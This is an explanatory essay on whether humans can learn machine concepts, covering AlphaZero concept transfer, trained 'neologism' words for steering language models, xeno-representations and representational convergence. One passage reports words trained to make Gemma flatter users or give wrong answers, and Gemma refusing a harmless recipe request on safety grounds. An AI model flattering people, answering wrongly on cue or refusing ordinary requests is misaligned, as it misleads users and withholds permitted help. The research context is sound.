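The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although the program had not been trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't already have.

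AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers extracted concepts from both:

1. Find positions where the program and a slightly weaker version of it choose different moves. The right move there probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. Run the search from each position, and record the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse lines that it rejects.
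3. Look for a direction v in the network's activations along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.
4. Keep the directions that pass a test of teachability and a test of novelty.

Step 3 amounts to choosing the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a rejected line. Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of v to zero, which should help isolate a single concept. Setting every entry of v to zero would satisfy the formula as it stands, so a working program must also require some margin. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

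The teachability test used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. Before training, the student agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

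For the novelty test, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from human games. In the layer they relied on most, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the candidates after both tests. However, the novelty test only compares games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom arises in human play.

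The students in the final experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each saw four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, with no hint about what the concepts were. They gave their moves, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
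|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to draw a black pawn forward, then retreats it to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which makes a later sacrifice of White's queen worthwhile. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two afterwards.

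Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but with that mix of rises, ties and falls it must be at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than their standard error implies.

A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, as the program's student did. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the latter possibility but think it less likely for players who always look for unobvious moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

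The scoring is also only a rough guide to understanding. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. One player found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed part of the plan behind it, and later failed a new puzzle on the same concept.

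Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite the experiment as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", which is a stronger claim than Schut and colleagues' own "proof of concept". The experiment also gives little support to the case for new words, because nobody coined any. Schut and colleagues write that they used puzzles to bypass the need for a new language. The grandmasters discussed the ideas in ordinary chess terms, and one explained that the bishop move was clever because it provoked the pawn. The researchers describe another concept as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, though they warn that such labels oversimplify.

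They suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes similar interaction with language models, which could track what a person has understood and adapt their explanations during a conversation.

### How a model learns a new word

A language model can learn a new word without any change to the rest of its parameters. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, describe the method, which works as follows:

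1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of some unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Collect examples of the concept. To make a word for one-sentence answers, the researchers had a stronger model answer 700 questions in one sentence, three times each. They paired each answer with one of the ordinary, longer kind.
3. Add a request to each question, such as "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new word.
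4. Freeze the model and adjust only the new embedding, so that the example answers become more likely and the ordinary ones less likely.

The loss, written out in full by a follow-up paper, is

L = −log σ(β(d − d₀)) − log σ(β(log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)))

where d = log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is the example answer, y⁻ is the ordinary answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. A subscript 0 marks values from before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term shrinks as the model's preference for the example answer grows beyond its original level. The second shrinks as the example answer becomes more likely in absolute terms.

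Nobody gives the model a definition, so the examples define the word. A prompt that doesn't contain it gets the same response as before.

The main tests used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and measured how much of the gap between its normal behaviour and the examples a word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

Normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to about 22 would close half the gap. The researchers also asked Gemma to describe each word and give synonyms for it, and tested whether these worked in the word's place.

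| Concept | New word | Gemma's long description | Gemma's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked very well for every concept except long answers. But the stronger model had produced the examples by following short English instructions, such as one to flatter the user as much as possible, so existing words had already captured all seven concepts. In another test, with concepts such as references to islands, the new words did about as well as English descriptions, or slightly better, for four of five concepts.

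Training may not always be necessary. On five of the concepts, the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead. Gemma closed only 46% of the gap, but two larger models did better, with Gemini 2.5 Flash closing 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%.

### Where a trained word does better than English

New words look more useful when the model understands an instruction but doesn't follow it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked an earlier Gemma model to ensure that its answers had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. None of its answers to their test questions did, but many were long enough once a trained word replaced "ensure". In another experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it would have had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses. A word trained to produce varied answers raised that chance considerably. English can already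 describe both goals, so the new words improved control over the model without improving anyone's understanding of it.

The researchers also trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The answers it rated lowest were often refusals, so the word did reveal something about Gemma's standards, though the researchers could have learned this by reading the ratings. The word's effect on the ratings was also modest. Answers meant to be extremely good averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for those meant to be extremely bad.

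One new word stands for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. People can calculate this property but would struggle to recognise it. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when it contained the trained word. A person can use the word to get more of these answers without knowing what they have in common.

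Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words directly with plain English in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained two words for Mistral 7B, another small open model.

| Method | Gap closed, answers under 50 words | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
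| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |

Fine-tuning did badly on short answers mainly because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Measured by the median answer, fine-tuning closed 86.9% of the gap. The new words beat fine-tuning while adjusting only 4,096 numbers instead of 3.4 million, but Park, Ramamurthi and Terry didn't look for the best fine-tuning settings. The English instruction, which needed no training, matched the new word on one concept and beat it on the other.

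### The "lack" answer

Gemma's new words had appeared only in requests, so it was not obvious that the model could describe them. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for ten synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. The etymology was nonsense, but when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

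Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it makes models answer briefly, although people wouldn't take it to mean brevity. The word closes about 65% of the gap, so it is a loose synonym even for Gemma. They also didn't test people, some of whom might guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out. Asking for a "text answer" lowered the average to 17.7 sentences, while asking for a "record answer" had no effect. Both "text" and "record" came from Gemma's lists. A test with odd words that Gemma hadn't suggested would show how much of the effect comes from making a strange request.

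Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect the embedding the new word started from. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". This may be one reason the first synonym closed only 25% of the gap on average.

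To get longer descriptions, the researchers put 12 questions about each word to Gemma, such as what kind of responses the word referred to. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the replies into an instruction, which replaced the word in the prompt. This closed 83% of the gap, but a description can pass the test without being right. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, yet it called for random words or strings of characters, while the original examples were answers with mistakes. A judge that scores only how wrong an answer is will give gibberish the highest score. The reconstruction score of natural language autoencoders has a similar weakness.

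Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the word that made Gemma overuse "like", Gemini simply detected how often "like" appeared in the replies. Models may also fail to describe what they have learned. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which applies the idea to longer trained prompts, reports that models often produce a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant instead.

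Mistral sometimes described its new word for child-friendly answers with words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park, Ramamurthi and Terry suggest that these were failed attempts to write the new word, rather than terms the model had coined for its own concepts. Training had shown the model how to read the new word but not how to write it.

### Do trained words behave like other words?

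A person who knows the word "flattery" can recognise flattery as well as produce it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether this holds for trained words, using two small Qwen models and three concepts. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~c answer" failed in 11 of 12 tests because the models couldn't reliably use them to tell which answers showed the concept. When training also included questions about naming, recognising and comparing the concept, the words passed in 17 of 18 runs. Training examples therefore define a word only for the kinds of use they cover.

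Combining words has been harder than "houseboat" suggests. When Hewitt and colleagues trained words with a single sentence pattern, using one word alone in that pattern closed 101% of the gap on average, but asking for two concepts at once closed 52%. Training with more patterns raised the two-concept figure to 76%. When Park, Ramamurthi and Terry asked for answers that were both short and suitable for children, the answers closed 84.5% of the gap in length but only 23.4% in suitability. Simple modifiers worked better. Putting "not" before the child-friendly word made Mistral's answers more technical, and "anti-" made them more technical still.

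*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports more success with a second stage of training that teaches the model a special word for "and". This word also worked for behaviours and combinations missing from its training, and the method controlled models better than English instructions did. But speakers can join an ordinary new noun to others with the "and" they already know, so trained words don't yet fit into language as easily as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim hoped.

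### Representations that people may never understand

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect people to learn at least some of a machine's concepts. Pierucci and colleagues consider the stronger possibility that a model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations.

Supporters of this view imagine a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Something overturns an expectation" roughly fits all of these, but the feature might represent something more specific that no human concept matches.

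Their most useful point is that researchers can identify a representation without interpreting it. Someone who had never heard of wet roads could find the direction (1, −1) in the two-unit braking network and measure how much moving the activations that way lengthens the predicted distance at various speeds. She could call the direction D1 and predict its effects without knowing that it stands for a wet road. The new word would be enough to identify the direction, but to interpret it she would have to learn what the word refers to.

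Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions:

1. A network's activations at one point in its computation form a state. Any set of states is a property, which divides the states inside the set from those outside it.
2. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can go into one endless numbered list.
3. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that no such list can contain every set of states.
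4. So some properties have no finite description.

A real network has a finite number of states, but a network with N states has 2ᴺ properties, one for each set of states. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. There are only about 10¹⁴³ different texts of 100 letters and spaces, so almost none of these properties can be described in a text of that length.

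The mathematics is correct but proves only that indescribable distinctions are possible. The same argument applies to the braking model. A car's speed can be any positive number, so there are more sets of speeds than descriptions. Yet the model, 2x², can be described completely in one line and uses none of the indescribable sets. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that it is an empirical question which distinctions a trained model uses.

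Their own definition of a description weakens the argument further, because it includes computer code and phrases such as "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t". A network stored on a computer has a finite list of parameters, so anything it computes has a description of this kind, however long. It therefore never uses the properties that have no finite description. It may still use properties that have no description people can understand, but counting can't settle whether it does.

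Their better argument is that most methods start from a concept people already have, or keep only the features people can label, so finding familiar concepts isn't surprising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also says that research has neglected concepts specific to machines. But Tigges and colleagues chose no concepts in advance, and short descriptions still usually identified the text that activated a neuron. This makes unfamiliar concepts in single neurons less likely, though the test was easy, and a description could pass it and still miss a finer distinction.

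Pierucci and colleagues propose three requirements for a representation to be a candidate for a new word. It must recur across many contexts. Changing it must have specific effects that random changes of the same size don't have. And attempts to interpret it must produce weak or conflicting labels while the representation stays stable. But the labels may be poor because the method of interpretation is poor. The Llama neuron that adds "John" could have looked like a good candidate to anyone who saw only the unrelated questions that activate it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

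Their examples of xeno-representations are all imaginary, including a point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The faint patterns that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs are a real candidate. Researchers can produce them and show that they change a network's answer, but nobody can say what they depict. Coining a word for one of these patterns would be easy, but learning it would be much harder because people can barely see the examples, whereas the grandmasters could see every piece in AlphaZero's puzzles.

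## The view that models and humans will come to share concepts

If models were converging on human concepts anyway, people would have little need for new words. Supporters of this view accept that today's networks draw some odd distinctions. They expect better models to lose most of them, because people and models learn from the same world and some ways of dividing it up work better than others.

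### Two reasons to expect shared concepts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as a photograph and its caption are each a partial record of the same event.

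They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for a network that must solve many tasks than for one that must solve a few. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to reach it. Training also favours simple solutions, which leaves large networks fewer ways to differ.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. There, certain networks that learn which things occur together end up with

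similarity of a and b = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + a constant

If snow and skis occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 10, whether the network learned from pictures or from captions. The proof assumes that every picture and caption identifies the event completely, which Huh and colleagues admit is not true of real pictures and captions. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

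*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from physics rather than neural networks. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions soon wipe out all information about single particles, leaving little more than the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. An abstraction, in this sense, is a short summary of everything about a system that matters far away from it.

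The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that most physical systems have compact summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. Evidence that neural networks learn similar representations supports the last claim, but it doesn't test whether the summaries match human concepts.

One commenter on *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that even people, whose brains are nearly identical, divide the world differently, and gave the example of ancient cultures that had no concept of zero. Another commenter thought "tree" was a better candidate for a natural abstraction than "justice", which depends on human instincts and history. Wentworth replied that different minds may use different natural abstractions, but that there are gaps between these abstractions, so a tribe on the equator may have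 no concept of snow, but nobody has a concept that is only slightly different from snow. Such gaps would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. The idea fits less well with GoogLeNet, which has several units for slightly different floppy ears, though Wentworth allows for finer and coarser versions of a concept.

### How to measure agreement

Comparing two networks unit by unit is usually pointless, since nothing makes the first unit of one correspond to the first unit of the other. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest neighbours:

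1. Run the same n inputs through both networks.
2. For each input, list the k other inputs with the closest representations in each network.
3. Find the share of the k that appears on both lists, and average it over all inputs.

In symbols,

m = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

where N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the two lists for input i. Suppose one network represents a car by its speed and another by its predicted braking distance, 2x². With four cars and k = 1, the lists are:

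| Speed | Predicted distance | Nearest car by speed | Nearest car by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Speed 2 | Speed 2 |
| 2 | 8 | Speed 2.8 | Speed 1 |
| 2.8 | 15.7 | Speed 2 | Speed 2 |
| 4 | 32 | Speed 2.8 | Speed 2.8 |

Three of the four match, so the score is 0.75. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, or 0.33 here. Four of the 24 ways to pair the cars in one network with the cars in the other score 0.75, so a test with four cars proves little.

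The measure does not depend on how far away the neighbours are. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities that the networks assign to all pairs of inputs, so it also reflects the overall arrangement of the representations.

### Do better models agree more?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar corresponded to the pictures the vision models represented as similar.

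The highest score Huh and colleagues found was only 0.16. They used k = 10, so two networks with that score share, on average, between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above chance, which is about 0.01 for a thousand pairs, but most of the neighbours still differ. The paper leaves open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. If its representations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

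Their correction shuffles the inputs so that pictures no longer go with their captions, and repeats the whole analysis many times. If τ is a score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, then

corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards 0.45. For mutual neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian hypothesis, on which networks come to agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about the distances between them.

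The correction can't remove a resemblance that comes from shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, with random parameters, had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and concludes that training made the models less alike in that comparison. This is another reason to distrust CKA, though it doesn't explain why neighbours match better in more capable models.

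### Agreement with people

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks can draw the same distinction without anyone understanding it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity measures can't determine what a representation is about. If a unit responds to horses and to cows seen at dusk, it may represent horses and make mistakes, or it may represent either animal. A second network whose unit responded the same way would match the first perfectly in either case.

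Some evidence suggests that the features networks share with each other are also the ones they share with people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared many vision networks with scans of human brains. The dimensions that recurred across networks best matched the brain. A network reduced to fewer than ten of these dimensions resembled the brain nearly as much as before. This fits the earlier finding that metamers, which people can't recognise, usually fool only the network they were made for. But ten dimensions are too few to cover everything people distinguish.

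If better models are converging on human concepts, they should also judge similarity more as people do. To test this, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, gave many networks the three-picture odd-one-out test that Mahner and colleagues used for VGG-16. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. Because people often disagree with each other, even a perfect model could match them only about 67% of the time.

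The number of parameters made no difference to how closely a network matched people, and accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.10 with that match. The training data and the loss function mattered much more. Networks trained on pictures with captions were among the best, but those trained on 6.6 billion pictures did about as well as those trained on 400 million. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the gap.

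Their results also give some support to the view that the gap is shallow. When they reweighted and mixed each network's activations to fit human choices, the best networks matched people on 60% to 61.5% of new pictures, more than three quarters of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Most of the information people use was therefore already in these networks, but it was weighted differently than people weight it.

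### Training vision models towards human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues later changed the networks themselves (*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, 2025). They first adjusted one vision model to fit millions of human odd-one-out choices, including how unsure people were. They then used this model to judge ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, far more than people could label, and fine-tuned other networks to imitate its judgments.

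They tested the results on new human judgements of three kinds:

| The three pictures show | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Networks can score higher than people because the majority's answer counts as correct, and a typical person sometimes disagrees with it. Two Gemini models, which handle both text and pictures, did about as well as the better vision models had done before the extra training, and much worse than the retrained models.

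The biggest gains came with broad categories. Before the training, one ordinary network represented lizards as similar to plants and fruits of the same colour or texture; afterwards, it grouped them with other animals. The retraining also raised accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which the networks had to learn new classes from one labelled picture per class.

This supports Wentworth's claim that human categories are good summaries of the world. It is less favourable to the idea that good learners will find those categories unaided, since these networks needed human judgements to do so. Those judgements came from particular people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that judgements of similarity may vary between cultures.

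### Are language models getting closer?

Larger language models tend to match people better, but size may not be the reason. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models which of two things was more like a third, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. From 35,000 answers per model, they built a map of 128 objects and compared it with a human map. The closeness of the match correlated with the number of parameters (0.45), but size did not significantly improve the prediction once they accounted for other features of the models. The best predictor was instruction tuning, further training on following requests. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests.

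Progress is also uneven. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models' word ratings were closer to people's on most dimensions, but not on emotion or on how alive something is. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) found that models and people gave sentences similar ratings for qualities such as sarcasm, but differed in which sentences they rated alike. They also found that model size made little difference.

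*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) provides the clearest case of models agreeing with each other instead of with people. Researchers wrote 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions, then asked 72 people and eight language models to imagine each one and rate it on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. Different models gave more similar ratings for the same emotion than different groups of people did. The models' ratings also varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions than people's did. A simple classifier identified the emotion from a model's ratings with a score of 0.63 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.26 with people's ratings.

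Newer and more capable models drew the sharpest boundaries, so on this measure models became less like people as they improved. The commenter who doubted that "justice" was natural would probably have expected this. Studdiford and colleagues likewise found a closer match for concrete objects.

### Does human training data pull models towards human categories?

People may steer models towards human concepts even if models wouldn't learn them from nature alone. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a model has to learn the categories used in English to predict English captions. Instruction tuning rewards answers that people find sensible, and developers can train directly on similarity judgements. Huh and colleagues raise this possibility as a weakness in their own argument, since models may look alike because their developers want human-like systems.

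The evidence for this pull toward human concepts is good for objects. Vision models trained with captions are closer to people, and so are language models after instruction tuning. For emotions, the results depend on the question. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning also brought models closer to people on which emotion words are alike. But *Too Categorical to be Human* followed one family of models through training and found that the emotions were too uniform from the start and that later training on human preferences hardly changed this.

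The pressure toward shared concepts may be weakest where models go beyond what people know, as AlphaZero did in chess. Language models increasingly learn from problems with checkable answers, where a correct solution earns a reward whether or not a person would have thought of it. In the few models that Studdiford and colleagues could follow, this kind of training did less than the other stages to bring the models closer to people. Differences from people can also be improvements. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) reports that models completed analogies differently from people, and that raters preferred many of the answers only models gave.

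Such a gap could still be temporary. On this version of the view, humans and models come to share concepts partly because humans learn new ones. For example, cultures without zero adopted it once someone showed them its use.

### What shared neighbours would mean for similar cases

An explanation by similar cases works best if the person and the model agree about which cases are most similar. They don't need to agree about the distances between unrelated cases. The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, but it still includes agreement about nearest neighbours, which is the part that matters for this kind of explanation.

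However, the agreement may be too coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by Koepke and colleagues that measured how much an input's k nearest neighbours overlap between vision and language models. The overlap fell sharply as the test set grew if k stayed the same, but held steady if k grew in proportion. Networks therefore seem to agree more on an input's general neighbourhood than on its closest neighbours. A program that shows the three nearest photographs out of a million relies on the neighbours that networks agree on least. People and vision models also often disagreed about things within a single category, and the nearest cases usually come from the same category.

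Retraining a network on human judgements could help models and humans share concepts. Before retraining, a faithful explanation of why the network recognised a lizard might be a picture of a fruit. Afterwards, it would be a picture of another animal, and it would still be faithful because the network itself had changed. But if someone used the retrained network to choose examples to explain the original network's predictions, the explanation would be plausible but wrong.

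People's sense of similarity also changes with the question. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected distance as a model of similarity in 1977, both for this reason and because people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances work well if the weight of each dimension can vary with context. A driver worried about ice and a driver worried about speed would want to see different past cases, but a program with one fixed measure of distance would show them both the same ones.
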